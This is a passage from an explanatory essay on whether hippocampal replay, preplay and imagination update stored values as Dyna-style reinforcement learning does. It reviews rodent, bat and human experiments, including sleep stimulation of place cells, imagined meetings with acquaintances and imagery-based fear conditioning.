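Both sides may be partly right. Grosmark and Buzsáki (2016), in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences*, found that sequences in a new environment combine two groups of cells. One group fires fast, is not very place-specific, and changes little between the sleep before an experience and the sleep after it. The other group fires slowly and becomes much more place-specific as the animal explores. An analysis would therefore tend to find order before the experience if it relied mainly on the fast cells, and learning if it relied mainly on the slow ones.

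Even if the outline of a sequence exists beforehand, experience has to fit it to the track. Dragoi and Tonegawa's later paper, *Development of schemas revealed by prior experience and NMDA receptor knock-out* (2013), reports that when normal mice ran their first track, the stretch in which a typical place cell fired shrank by about 8 centimetres between the first session and the second. In mice without NMDA receptors in area CA3, it shrank by less than 1 centimetre, and these mice caught up only the next day.

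### Preplay without knowledge of the coming place

Even if preplay is real, it isn't necessarily imagination, although the brain seems to picture a place before the animal arrives. In *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay*, Breffle, Germaine and colleagues (2024) built a network that shows why.

They sorted simulated neurons at random into overlapping clusters and let neurons excite each other only within a cluster. The main version had 15 clusters, and neurons belonged to an average of 1.25 clusters each. On a simulated track, the neurons received location cues that were strongest at one end and weakened steadily towards the other. Neurons in the same cluster tended to receive these cues with similar strength, so they tended to fire in similar parts of the track.

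When the researchers turned off the location cues to simulate sleep, bursts of activity still arose on their own. Neurons that shared a cluster fired close together in time because they excited each other, and neurons that belonged to two clusters linked those clusters. As a result, neurons that would fire at nearby places on the track also tended to fire close together in a burst. The researchers could therefore decode paths along the track from the bursts, even though the network contained no map of the track and had learned nothing from it. This preplay was best when the clusters were distinct but overlapped a little.

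The match therefore came from the wiring, which shaped both the bursts in sleep and the firing on the track. The bursts did not represent the track until the simulated animal ran there. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* (Pfeiffer, 2018) similarly raises the possibility that replay in general may sometimes be only an incidental reflection of groups of cells that were already connected.

A model can't prove that a mouse's hippocampus works this way, although Breffle and colleagues found broadly similar place cell activity in recordings from rats. But it does mean that we can't infer foresight from preplay. A mouse that has never seen a track doesn't know of any places or rewards on it, so it can't use them in a Dyna backup. Its cells fire in some order, and the experimenter finds out later which places they come to represent.

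Preplay in inexperienced animals could still be useful, because a stock of ready-made sequences might help a mouse map a new place quickly. But it is weak evidence even for the first of the four claims, that the brain generates events that are not happening, because there is no sign that the sequences represent events. Researchers also use the word "preplay" for the rats that watched food going into an arm, but that case is different because the sequences appeared only after the rats had information about the arm.

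### Imagination as recombination

People usually picture an unfamiliar place by combining parts of familiar ones, so recombination is a better candidate mechanism for imagination than preplay. Recombination doesn't require knowledge of the future, but the brain must store the parts separately to combine them in new ways.

*Imagining the future* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025) describes a model, proposed by Bakermans and colleagues in 2025, that treats a place cell as a memory of a combination of landmarks. In one room, a cell might fire in the corner beside the table and the door. If the table and door are in different positions in the next room, the brain can keep what it knows about each and combine the two differently. Replay does this combining in the model, so a simulated mouse can build a map of a room without walking through all of it. The simulated mouse often learned much faster than a mouse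 that had to experience each step.

The model predicts that some place cells will be silent at a location until they fire during a replay, and will respond there from then on. The researchers reanalysed recordings from rats that had to remember where a reward was hidden, and found cells that behaved this way. This ties a particular replay to a lasting change in the map, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two sequences. It doesn't show that the replay caused the change, because a cell that was about to become active for some other reason might fire first in a replay. Adding a place to the map is also different from learning a new value.

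*The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond space. A generative model links hidden causes to the sensory data they produce. In perception, the brain infers the probable cause Z from the data X by estimating p(Z|X). For example, a child who sees puddles and wet pavement infers that it has been raining. In imagination, the brain starts with a cause and generates data that would fit it by sampling from p(X|Z), so the child can picture a rainy day that has not happened. On this view, replay is a series of such samples, and the brain can train itself on them when no sensory data are coming in.

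In one experiment, mice learned a chain of associations, from X to Y and from Y to Z. During later hippocampal ripples, the cells for X and Z fired together without the cells for Y. The mice had never experienced X leading directly to Z, so the hippocampus seems to have represented a link that was inferred rather than remembered.

If the hippocampus could combine anything with anything, its sequences would be useless for learning, because most combinations are impossible. In an opinion piece, Nalluru and colleagues suggest that the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which represents the general structure of spaces and tasks, restricts replay to plausible sequences. They predict that silencing part of this cortex during ripples would allow replay to produce implausible sequences, but this is still unconfirmed.

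Spens and Burgess described in 2024 how a brain might acquire such a generator. In their model, the hippocampus stores individual experiences and replays them to a second network, which gradually learns what experiences of each kind have in common. When the second network rebuilds a scene from incomplete information, it fills the gaps with typical content. It can also produce scenes that never took place.

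This fits the student's situation better than any maze does. She has probably been on a ferry, worked in a school laboratory and watched films about the sea, and a generator trained on these experiences could give her a detailed picture of a survey ship. But where she had no information, the generator would fill in typical details, and she couldn't tell from the picture which details those were.

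### From metres to years

Until recently, researchers studied replay mostly on tracks 1 or 2 metres long, and never on one longer than about 10 metres. A single replay usually covers most of a track that short. Eliav, Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *Fragmented replay of very large environments in the hippocampus of bats*, recorded from seven fruit bats that flew back and forth in tunnels 130 or 200 metres long. Flying from one end to the other took 15 to 32 seconds. A replay of the whole tunnel would have to be either extremely fast or several seconds long.

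Across 7,213 replays in bats, the median replay lasted 210 milliseconds and covered 8.1 metres, or about 6% of the tunnel. About 25 such fragments, laid end to end, would cover 200 metres. The fragments often depicted events that mattered to the bat, such as landings and encounters with other bats. The median replay ran 6.4 times faster than flight. Eliav and colleagues consider this compression similar to that in rodents, whereas Bush and Burgess (2025), in *Neural sequences*, describe it as lower in bats.

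One-step backups can learn from short fragments, since a series of them could carry value through a long tunnel as long as each began where another ended. The speed of replay is more of a problem. At the bats' rate, the student's ten years of training would take about nineteen months to replay, and at the twenty-fold rate often given for rats, it would take six months.

If her brain evaluates the career by anything like replay, it must therefore use much larger steps, such as finishing a degree and then joining a survey. This is possible in principle, because the one-step rule works the same way whether a step takes a second or a year. The mice that went from X to Z without Y suggest that hippocampal sequences can skip intermediate steps, but the skipped step was a single link in a laboratory task. This evidence also comes from other species. According to Bush and Burgess, the two recent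 bat studies were the first to show such sequences of single-cell activity outside rodents, and they call for similar recordings from large populations of neurons in people.

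## Does replay change what animals and people value?

A rat may replay the path to food because it already values the food, in which case the replay may not have changed anything. To support the second of the four claims, that imagined sequences change stored values, an experimenter has to intervene while the sequences occur and then measure what the animal prefers.

### Rewarding a place cell during sleep

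De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation*, came closest to doing this. They implanted electrodes in each mouse's hippocampus, to record place cells, and in its medial forebrain bundle, a nerve tract that mice will work to have stimulated. As a mouse explored an open arena, the experimenters chose a cell that fired in one part of it. The mouse then slept for an hour in its home cage. When a computer detected the cell firing, it stimulated the tract about 2 milliseconds later.

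A mouse received about 580 of these rewards in an hour, nearly all in slow-wave sleep. About 37% came during ripples, although ripples took up only 1.4% of the time asleep. The stimulation did not wake the mice.

Back in the arena, the five mice spent four to five times as long as before in the part where the cell fired. They started outside it and reached it sooner than before. The preference seemed to weaken by the third and fourth one-minute trials, as we would expect, since the mice found no reward there. Two other mice did not find the stimulation rewarding and developed no preference. Across all seven, the mice that found the stimulation more rewarding when awake showed a stronger preference after sleep.

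The size of the effect is more persuasive than its statistics, which rest on a small sample. The experimenters implanted 40 mice but could use only ten, five for this test and five for a version in which the mice were awake. They excluded most of the others before any pairing because they could not isolate a suitable cell. The reported p-value of 0.043 is an approximation, and with five animals the exact version of the test cannot give a value below 0.0625. The experimenters also knew which condition each mouse was in.

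The experiment shows that a sleeping brain can attach reward to a place the animal is not in. The reward was artificial, delivered by an electrode hundreds of times in an hour. In a Dyna backup, it would have to come from the mouse's own world model, or the value would have to come from the next place. The mice had also already visited the place, so the experiment does not test whether this can happen for places an animal has never been.

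It is also unclear what the mice learned. De Lavilléon and colleagues argue that the mice formed an explicit memory of reward at that place and used it to pursue a goal, because they headed straight there. If so, the pairing may have changed their world model, and after waking they may have worked out where to go. But a higher stored value for the place would produce much the same behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters could have made the stimulation worthless to the mice before the test and checked whether they still went there.

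### What happens without ripples

Other experimenters have disrupted natural ripples instead of adding a reward to them. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning*, rats learned two identical navigation tasks each day and rested for an hour after each. After one task, electrical stimulation disrupted hippocampal activity during ripples, and the rats learned that task more slowly. ESPCI Paris' *Role of sleep in memory processes* describes a similar 2009 result from Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues, who suppressed ripples during sleep.

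Slower learning could mean that the rats failed to update the values of places along the route, forgot the route, or had a less reliable map of the maze. The last explanation is plausible because silencing place cells during ripples tends to make their firing locations unstable. These experiments measured only whether the rats reached the reward, which requires both a map and values, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

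Two results bear more directly on value. In a maze that rats already knew well, large rewards improved their memory for the rewarded place when the task was demanding, and disrupting ripples reduced this benefit. *Emerging many-to-one weighted mapping in hippocampus-amygdala network underlies memory formation* reports an experiment in which mice received shocks in a particular box. For the next two hours, while the mice rested or slept, the experimenters inhibited neurons in the basolateral amygdala, a region important for learning what is threatening, whenever they detected a large hippocampal ripple. The mice later remembered the danger less well. This result is more specific than one from disrupting ripples, because it suggests that activity in an evaluating region at the time of ripples matters. Still, the mice had actually received the shocks, so the ripples may have preserved a value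 they had already learned.

### Reward or surprise

If replay does update values, the hippocampus probably has to influence the ventral striatum, a brain region whose cells respond to reward and to signs of it. *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information* reports that in four sleeping rats, hippocampal cells representing places reactivated slightly before striatal cells representing reward. The researchers left open whether this reactivation causes any learning.

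Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, examined whether rats preferentially replay rewarding experiences or surprising ones. These are hard to tell apart while a rat is still learning, because it finds most rewards surprising. Their maze had three arms, which at first gave sugar water on 75%, 50% and 25% of valid visits. Once a rat knows these odds, the same reward surprises it much less in the 75% arm than in the 25% arm.

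The researchers fitted several versions of a Dyna-like model to the choices of six rats over 22 daily sessions. The versions differed in what they replayed between sessions. The version that replayed the choice with the largest recent prediction error predicted the rats' behaviour better than one without replay, even when it replayed only a single trial between sessions. Replaying choices at random, or in proportion to their value, did not improve the predictions.

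The successful version had five adjustable parameters, compared with four for random or reward-based replay and three for no replay, which gave it some advantage. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the trials, so it seems to depend on how the rats learned over time, not just on the model's extra flexibility.

In three other rats, the researchers recorded from both the hippocampus and the ventral striatum. They looked for pairs of cells that had been active together during the task and were active together again during ripples afterwards. Among pairs with one cell in each region, those that reactivated most had been especially active as the rat approached an arm likely to give a reward, a pattern that resembles a prediction of reward. Among pairs within the striatum, those that reactivated most had been more active after a less expected reward, which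 resembles a prediction error.

We would expect a brain that updates its values offline to show both signals. But Roscow and colleagues did not alter the replay, and they inferred the rats' values from choices made before and after rest. They acknowledge that other factors probably affect replay too. In an earlier experiment, for instance, rats replayed one end of a track less often after its reward disappeared, although the missing reward should have caused a large prediction error. Mattar and Daw's simulated agent did the same.

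Some striatal replay also does not need the hippocampus. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* reports that the dorsolateral striatum of sleeping mice still replayed sequences from a learned movement task after large hippocampal lesions. So a change in striatal activity after sleep would not by itself show that the hippocampus had simulated anything.

The hippocampus also comes to anticipate reward during ordinary experience. Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, followed neurons in seven mice for several weeks as the mice learned to touch the correct square on a screen for milkshake. Of the 225 tracked neurons that responded to the reward, 47 (21%, against 5% expected by chance) fired progressively earlier over the sessions. In 28 of those 47, the response moved so far that the neuron came to signal the approach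 to the reward or the touch on the screen.

This shift resembles the way the dopamine burst moves from a reward to the cue that predicts it. A simulation reproduced the pattern by using prediction errors to shift the place cells, as long as the discount factor was above 0.1. In McGill University's *Hippocampus does more than store memories* (2026), the senior author, Mark Brandon, attributes the change to learning from prediction errors. That is plausible, but the researchers did not record prediction errors directly. They also made these recordings while the mice performed the task, so the shift could come entirely from real rewards and is not evidence about replay.

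### Planning the next move or preserving the past

Researchers have long disagreed about what waking replay is for. The Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021) introduces the dispute with the example of a parent playing hide-and-seek. When she thinks of the space behind the door, she may be planning to look there or remembering that she looked there last time.

Pfeiffer reviews the main evidence for planning. In one experiment, rats had learned to alternate between two arms of a maze and were right more than 85% of the time. Just before they chose, they replayed the correct path more often than the wrong one. In another, the goal moved to a new place every day. When rats were away from it, they mostly replayed paths from where they were to the goal, including combinations of start and end they had rarely or never used. The imagined paths of Jensen and colleagues' planning agent resembled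 rat replays from a maze like the second one. Unlike people, though, those rats did not pause longer when the goal was further away.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, gave rats a task that should have encouraged planning. The rats had to find which arm of a maze currently gave a reward, return to it for a while, and search again when the reward moved. They replayed often while they waited to choose an arm, but what they replayed did not predict where they went next. They were more likely to replay places where they had been rewarded in the past and places they had not visited recently.

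In another experiment, four rats could run to food on one side of a T-shaped maze or to water on the other. The experimenters deprived them of food on some days and water on others. The rats ran more often to whatever they lacked, but their replay shifted towards the other side. In 13 of 15 switches between hunger and thirst, replay shifted in the opposite direction to behaviour. The shift was already present before the first run of the day. Expecting to be thirsty the next day would not explain that, although it might well explain why a hungry rat would replay the way to water after its last run.

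These findings are a problem for the simplest planning account. They also fit poorly with Mattar and Daw's theory, which predicts that before a run the animal will mostly replay the route it expects to take. They fit better with the idea that replay preserves memories that recent experience has not refreshed. Rats that often switch between hunger and thirst would benefit from remembering both routes.

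Danger doesn't reliably produce planning either. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats learned that one arm of a maze gave shocks. They replayed mostly at the main reward site between trials, and their replay favoured neither the safe arm nor the shock arm. One rat twice replayed a path up the shock arm and then one up the safe arm, which looks like deliberation, but it had no choice of arm on those trials.

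*Awake replay* (2025), a review of work in rodents, finds only marginal evidence that waking replay guides immediate decisions. It favours two other roles: learning from events that are not currently happening, for use in later behaviour, and tagging certain memories so that the brain strengthens them during sleep.

The first role is close to Dyna. A Dyna agent may replay a path today that affects its choices only next week, so a mismatch between replay and the next choice is much stronger evidence against planning than against Dyna. But tagging would produce the same mismatch without changing any values. Gillespie and colleagues' recordings don't show whether the rats were updating the values of the old reward sites or simply keeping them in memory.

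Replay may also serve different purposes at different moments. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity in people choosing between paths. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more strongly when planning was more useful. After they learned the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently. The first result fits planning and the second fits preserving memories, and neither requires a change in stored values.

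### Changing an earlier choice without repeating it

Researchers can look for changed values in people with a method called retrospective revaluation. Suppose a woman learns that a left button leads to a red room worth $2 and a right button leads to a blue room worth $5. The experimenter then puts her directly into the red room, which now pays $9, and later brings her back to the buttons. As with the rat that found food in the once-empty chamber, a switch to the left button could mean that she updated its value before she returned to the buttons or that she worked out the answer when she saw them.

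Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) tried to test whether people update values as they learn or work out the answer later. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) reports that people in these experiments revalued their earlier choices, but not if they had to do a distracting task during learning. Distraction at that stage should matter much more if people update values as they learn. This reasoning holds only if the distracted people still learned the new rewards.

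Another result is harder to explain by planning. When the worth of later situations changed, this affected people's first choices even when no later stage followed. A good planner should have ignored those situations, but someone relying on stored values could easily make this mistake, because a stored value does not include a record of where it came from. This is some of the better evidence that people's stored values had changed, although the experiments did not measure replay.

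Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for replay in brain scans. People learned a two-stage task, relearned only the second stage, and then chose at the first stage again. In some blocks the best second-stage situation changed during relearning, while in control blocks the average rewards stayed the same. When brain activity during rest periods showed more signs of the first-stage situation, people were more likely to revise their first choice.

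The timing fits Dyna, since the reactivation came after the rewards had changed and before the final choice. But this kind of scan can show that someone is reactivating a situation, and is too slow to show a rapid sequence. The link is also only a correlation, and people who thought about the first stage while resting may have remembered the task better and planned better at the end.

Momennejad and colleagues also proposed that surprise triggers this replay, and a reviewer of *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* suggested a way to test that. Suppose the left option in a room pays $1 and the right option pays $8, and the two then swap. Both new payments are very surprising, but the best option in the room is still worth $8, so there is no reason to change the earlier choice that leads to that room. The swap should produce a lot of revaluation if surprise alone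 drives it, and none if people revalue only when the room's worth changes.

### Giving credit to an irrelevant shape

Doody and colleagues tried to observe stored values more directly by asking people to rate something that had no effect on reward. They adapted the two-stage task that Dolan and Dayan describe. The first choice was between two coloured shapes, and each colour led to its usual second stage 70% of the time. The experimenters told people that only the colour mattered, but still asked them at the end of each trial to rate how likely one of the shapes was to bring reward.

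Suppose someone picks a red chevron, arrives by the unusual route and wins. As with choices in the original task, a model-free learner would credit the chevron, while a learner who used the task's structure would credit the other colour, so the chevron should gain less or even lose. The two patterns are these:

| Route | Outcome | Rating if structure plays no part | Rating if structure plays a part |
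|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Win | Higher | Higher |
| Usual | No win | Lower | Lower |
| Unusual | Win | Higher | Lower |
| Unusual | No win | Lower | Higher |

The ratings of the 26 people in the main analysis were a mixture of the two. The simple effect of winning was about 8.8 percentage points on the researchers' ranked scale, and the effect of the task's structure was about 5.5. In a second experiment, 21 people did not know that colour determined the route. Their ratings showed a large effect of winning and almost none of structure, so the structure effect seems to require an accurate world model.

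Planning does not explain these ratings well, because a planner who knew that shape was irrelevant would rate all the shapes equally. Also, people had last chosen the shape about five trials earlier on average. It seems more likely that they used the world model when they received the reward and stored the result. This supports a central part of the Dyna idea, that a world model can train stored values.

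The study by Doody and colleagues doesn't show that replay did the training. They did not record brain activity, and a single adjustment at the moment of reward would be enough to produce the ratings. The ratings also did not affect behaviour in the main experiment, where people were no more likely to pick a shape again after it had won.

Brain scans from a related task give some support for replay. In *The Role of Neural Replay in Structure Learning and Value Generalization* (Renz, Grossman and colleagues, 2025), 52 people watched sequences of short video clips that ended in rewards. Three of the sequences shared a changing reward, so when the reward for one rose, people could infer that it had risen for the other two. After seeing one sequence, people reactivated other sequences that shared its reward. This reactivation was stronger when the rewards had just reversed, and stronger reactivation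 predicted better choices on the following trials.

However, the model that best explained people's choices did not need replay to pass an update from one sequence to the others. It grouped the three sequences under a single hidden cause with one stored value, so updating one sequence changed the value of all three at once. The reactivation could be how people updated the other sequences, or a sign that they had recognised which ones belonged together.

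### Recordings from inside the human brain

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and these electrodes can detect ripples. *Human hippocampal ripples prioritise model-based learning* reports recordings from 34 such patients, who had to infer the value of paths they had not taken from what they knew of a task's structure. After each reward, hippocampal ripples reflected how useful it would be to update each of these paths, and longer ripples did so more strongly. The paths most useful to update were reactivated elsewhere in the cortex at the same time. Patients whose ripples were more closely synchronised with the lateral frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, made better use of the task's structure.

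This is the closest match in people to Mattar and Daw's theory. The ripples came after a reward, when an update would be useful, and they reflected how useful it would be to update paths the patients had not just experienced. But the experimenters did not block or add ripples, so the ripples may have accompanied an update that happened elsewhere in the brain. The patients may also have been working out their next choice in advance, which would require thinking about the most valuable paths too. The evidence that values changed comes from the patients' choices, and the ripples were correlated with those choices.

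The patients were also inferring new values for paths within a task they had learned. *Human hippocampal ripples coordinate planning sequences and compositional representations in neocortex* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to imagination. In two tasks resembling LEGO, 28 patients had to work out how familiar parts fitted together in new arrangements. During ripples, their brains replayed the parts in possible orders, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex shifted towards the arrangement the patients had inferred. Stronger replay was associated with more efficient problem solving.

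The patients in He and colleagues' study were therefore constructing something new, as the third of the four claims requires. But the researchers measured how well the patients solved the puzzles, not whether what they wanted had changed. The results fit planning at least as well as Dyna, because the patients needed the answer at once and could have discarded it afterwards.

Researchers can also intervene in human sleep. In *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans*, they stimulated the prefrontal cortex in time with slow waves in the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus. This strengthened the coordination between ripples and other sleep rhythms, and people recognised more accurately what they had learned the day before. The same stimulation without the precise timing did not have this benefit. So far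 this is evidence about memory, but the method could be combined with retrospective revaluation. People would learn the buttons and the rooms, find out that the red room now gave a larger reward, and then sleep with or without the timed stimulation. If the people who received the timed stimulation pressed the left button more often, but remembered the rooms and their rewards no better than the others, the change would be hard to attribute to memory alone.

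## Can an imagined event act as a reward?

The experiment with the buttons and rooms would begin with rewards that people had received. An imagined event provides no actual reward, but the one-step rule still needs one. A Dyna agent takes the reward from its record of earlier events. The student has no such record for a survey ship, so if imagining a week on board changes what she wants, the reward must come from her own brain.

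### An innate reaction or a learned guess

In *Valence & Normativity*, AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes uses "valence" for how good or bad a thought seems to the brain thinking it, and he distinguishes two possible sources of valence. Sometimes an innate drive sets it directly. For example, when a hungry person starts eating, whatever she is thinking about at that moment seems good. The rest of the time, a learning system estimates the valence from past experience, and the estimate takes effect as if it were correct, which Byrnes calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

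Both could happen when the student imagines the ship. Picturing the deck heaving might make her feel slightly sick. That would be a new signal, and by the usual rule it would lower the value she puts on going to sea. She would at least learn how her body responds to the picture, although the picture might be wrong. Or she might feel pleased because her brain already rates something in the scene highly, in which case she would be learning from an estimate she already had.

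Suppose she values the ship at 5 and takes this estimate as the outcome of imagining it. The prediction error is 5 − 5 = 0, so the ship's value stays the same however often she imagines it. Now suppose she values the ship at 0 but her favourite teacher at 8, and imagines the teacher on board. With a learning rate of 0.1, and no discounting over a few seconds, the ship's value rises to 0.8 after one daydream and to about 5.2 after ten. She has still learned nothing about ships, because every daydream used the same estimate of her teacher. Ten real trips could have shown her that she gets seasick.

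Moving value from one event to another is sound in itself. A Dyna backup does the same thing, and it worked in the corridor because the agent had actually found a reward at the end. If the teacher really were going to be on board, the trip would be better. But the rule counts each repetition of a guess as new evidence, so the ship's value grows with the number of daydreams.

If someone often sees that people have liked her post when she opens Twitter, her brain comes to value opening Twitter. Byrnes suggests that, similarly, when one thought often leads to another, the first takes on some of the second's value, even if the events they represent never occur together. For example, someone thinking about the gym may alternate between keeping a New Year's resolution, which seems good, and the noise and cold, which seem bad. Over time the resolution becomes a little less attractive and the noise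 a little less unpleasant.

In this account, all value originally comes from innate drives, including social ones such as the drive to feel liked. The values in a daydream would therefore come from real signals, but those signals may be old and may have concerned something else. This is a theory, which the gym example only illustrates, but experiments on imagined events can test parts of it.

### Imagined meetings with acquaintances

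Dabas and colleagues used the pleasantness of an imagined meeting as the reward. They recruited 50 people, one of whom fell asleep in the scanner, and asked each to list 90 people they knew. From each list, the researchers chose six people the participant felt roughly neutral about and divided them into three pairs.

On each of 96 trials, the participant saw one name from the first pair and one from the second, and tried to choose the person who would bring the more pleasant scene. A sentence then described a scene with that person. The participant imagined it for eight seconds, then rated how pleasant the imagined meeting had been. The scene was pleasant on 80% of trials for the first pair and 30% for the second. The other scenes ranged from neutral to unpleasant. In one unpleasant scene, the acquaintance returned a bicycle broken. The third pair never appeared in the task and served as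 a baseline.

To model the choices, the researchers used a simple learning rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the value of the chosen person, and r is the pleasantness rating, reduced to two levels (pleasant or not). This is the one-step rule without the value of a next situation, because each trial ends with the scene. Every Q starts at 0.5. If the learning rate is 0.2, two pleasant meetings in a row raise an acquaintance's value to 0.6 and then 0.68, and an unpleasant one involving a broken bicycle then lowers it to 0.544. The larger the difference in value between two people, the more likely the model is to choose the one with the higher value.

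Participants increasingly chose people from the first pair, and the prediction-error rule matched their choices closely. The researchers compared it with four other models, using a score that penalises extra adjustable parameters. The prediction-error rule scored best for 32 of the 49 participants, a model that tended to repeat earlier choices scored best for 11, and the two combined scored best for the remaining 6. No participant was best described by random choice, or by a model that stayed with a person after a pleasant scene and switched after an unpleasant one.

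Choices alone would be weak evidence that imagined meetings had made anyone more likeable, because participants were asked to find the person who would bring pleasant scenes and could succeed by learning which names came before nice sentences. The researchers asked participants how much they liked all these people before and after the task. Compared with the baseline pair, liking rose for the pair with mostly pleasant scenes and did not change significantly for the other pair. Participants who had chosen the mostly pleasant pair more often tended to show a larger rise in liking for it relative to the other pair (a correlation of 0.40).

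In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum during the eight seconds of imagining increased with the prediction error the model calculated. Roscow and colleagues found reward signals in the same region in rats. When the prediction error was larger, the ventral striatum was also more closely coupled with the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, where activity patterns differed from one acquaintance to another. Dabas and colleagues infer that the striatal signal updated what participants had stored about each person. The data fit that inference, but the coupling is a correlation and cannot show which region influenced the other.

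### Did the imagining do the work?

The experimenters supplied the scenes, whereas the student would have to invent her own in a daydream. Participants could not know whether the next sentence would describe a birthday greeting or a broken bicycle, so what they read may have surprised them. Dabas and colleagues call the prediction error "endogenous", meaning it arises within the person. The pleasure may well have arisen that way, but at least part of the surprise came from the sentences on the screen.

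The researchers give two reasons to doubt that participants were only responding to the text. First, a pattern of brain activity that earlier work had linked to vivid thoughts about the future indicated vivid imagining in both conditions. The signal was stronger for the pair that brought mostly pleasant scenes. Within that condition, participants also gave more extreme pleasantness ratings to scenes they had apparently imagined more vividly.

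Their second answer concerns timing. A model in which the response lasted for the whole eight seconds fitted the striatal activity better than a model of a brief response to the sentence, which should be strongest soon after the sentence appears.

These answers make it unlikely that participants only read the sentences. But they don't fully distinguish picturing a scene from thinking about what a sentence means, which can also take several seconds. Pleasant scenes may also be easier to picture. A comparison group that judged, say, the grammar of the same sentences would have been useful.

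The simplest version of the theory does not easily explain why liking did not fall, because the prediction-error rule can lower values as well as raise them. Dabas and colleagues suggest three reasons. The scenes with the second pair were less vivid, many of them were neutral rather than unpleasant, and repeatedly imagining someone may increase liking for that person whatever happens in the scene. The third reason is plausible, since people often come to like things they encounter repeatedly, but it also means some of the increased liking for the first pair may have had little to do with reward.

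The experiment did not show that imagination can make something worse, although the senior author, Roland Benoit, says in *Your brain on imagination* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2025) that "You can paint the world black just by imagining it". Stronger evidence for this effect comes from studies of fear.

The experiment also didn't involve a distant outcome, and the researchers measured liking at the end of the same session. Nor can we tell from the results which of Byrnes's two sources supplied the reward. A birthday greeting might please someone because of an innate drive to be liked, or because years of birthdays have given greetings a high value, and the participant would give the same rating in either case.

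### Liked people in neutral places

An earlier experiment shows more clearly how an imagined scene can transfer an existing value to something neutral. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, asked people to name places and people they knew and to rate how much they liked each one. They then took 28 places that a participant felt neutral about and paired half with liked people and half with disliked people. The participant imagined meeting each person at the paired place three times, in a way that suited the place.

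Afterwards, participants liked the places more, and the rise was larger for places where they had imagined meeting someone they liked. This result comes from 18 people, because the researchers excluded 12 of the original 30, mostly for moving too much in the scanner. After publicly registering their plan, they repeated the behavioural part with 30 new participants and found the difference again. It was fairly large both times, at 0.87 and 0.69 standard deviations.

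The participants had not found out anything new about the places. They had not actually met anyone there, and often had no particular reason to think they would. The obvious source of the added value is that they already liked the person, as in the example of the teacher on the ship.

The brain scans support this reading. While participants imagined the meetings, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for judging worth, was higher when they liked the person more. This activity also predicted how much their liking for the place would rise, even after the researchers controlled for how much they liked the person. Benoit and colleagues take this as a sign that the change happened during the imagining and not when participants reconsidered the places at the final rating. This is a reasonable inference, though participants could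 also have remembered enjoying a scene when they rated the place again.

Places paired with disliked people also became more popular. The experiment had no places paired with neutral people, so it can't show whether a disliked companion reduced the rise or whether imagining a place three times accounts for most of the change. The researchers also found no sign that the hippocampus was involved in the transfer. They suggest that the hippocampus matters more when people combine unfamiliar things, since these participants knew the people and places well. If so, the result shows that imagined scenes can change values, but it doesn't support the idea that hippocampal sequences train those values.

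### Imagined shocks

Pain should be a better test of the first source, since the reaction to it is innate and measurable. In *Aversive Imagery Causes De Novo Fear Conditioning*, Mueller, Sperl and Panitz (2019) first trained people to imagine something unpleasant at one signal, something neutral at another, and nothing at a third. The researchers then showed three neutral faces, each of which usually ended with one of the signals. They ran the experiment with 45 people and again with 41. Although the participants had received no shock and no warning about the face linked with unpleasant imagery, they came to find it more threatening, unpleasant and arousing. When they saw it, their hearts slowed slightly and they startled more easily, both typical signs of fear.

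In *Imagery-based fear conditioning enhances the late positive potential*, Panitz and Mueller (2026) compared imagined pain with real pain. They randomly assigned 48 students to two groups of 24. One group imagined an electric shock to the forearm, following a script that described pain and cramping muscles. The other group received real shocks, set to a level each student found hard to tolerate. For comparison, the first group also imagined a harmless vibration, and the second group felt a real one.

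Faces paired with the imagined shock became more frightening than faces paired with the imagined vibration. They also produced a larger late positive potential, a brain response that is typically stronger when a picture matters to the viewer. The analysis favoured the conclusion that imagined and real shocks had similar effects on this response. Panitz and Mueller describe the effects on fear ratings as comparable too, but the evidence for that is thin. The difference in fear between faces paired with the shock and faces paired with the vibration was 0.71 standard deviations in the imagery group and 1.43 in the group that received real shocks. The gap between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, and a second analysis favoured neither equality nor a difference.

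Physical responses differed more clearly. Students who expected a real shock sweated more when they saw the face that came before it, but students who expected to imagine a shock did not. The students who imagined the shock did sweat more at the signal to imagine it than at the signal for the vibration, and their hearts sped up. Mueller's earlier participants had reacted the same way.

So imagining pain can trigger an immediate bodily reaction, as the first answer requires. The students also sweated more when they imagined the shock than when they imagined the vibration, so mental effort is an unlikely explanation unless a shock is harder to imagine. However, the reaction could be learned rather than innate. A student who had once touched an electric fence might react to the thought of a shock because of what she learned then, and the researchers did not ask about such experiences.

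The coloured shape that signalled the imagined shock may itself have become unpleasant during training, because the students knew they would have to imagine the shock when they saw it. The face could then have become frightening through being paired with this shape, even if the students imagined no pain at that stage. Panitz and Mueller accept this possibility and point out that something similar could happen outside the laboratory. Someone who often pictures a dog attacking may come to fear the dog, and then the park where she sees it.

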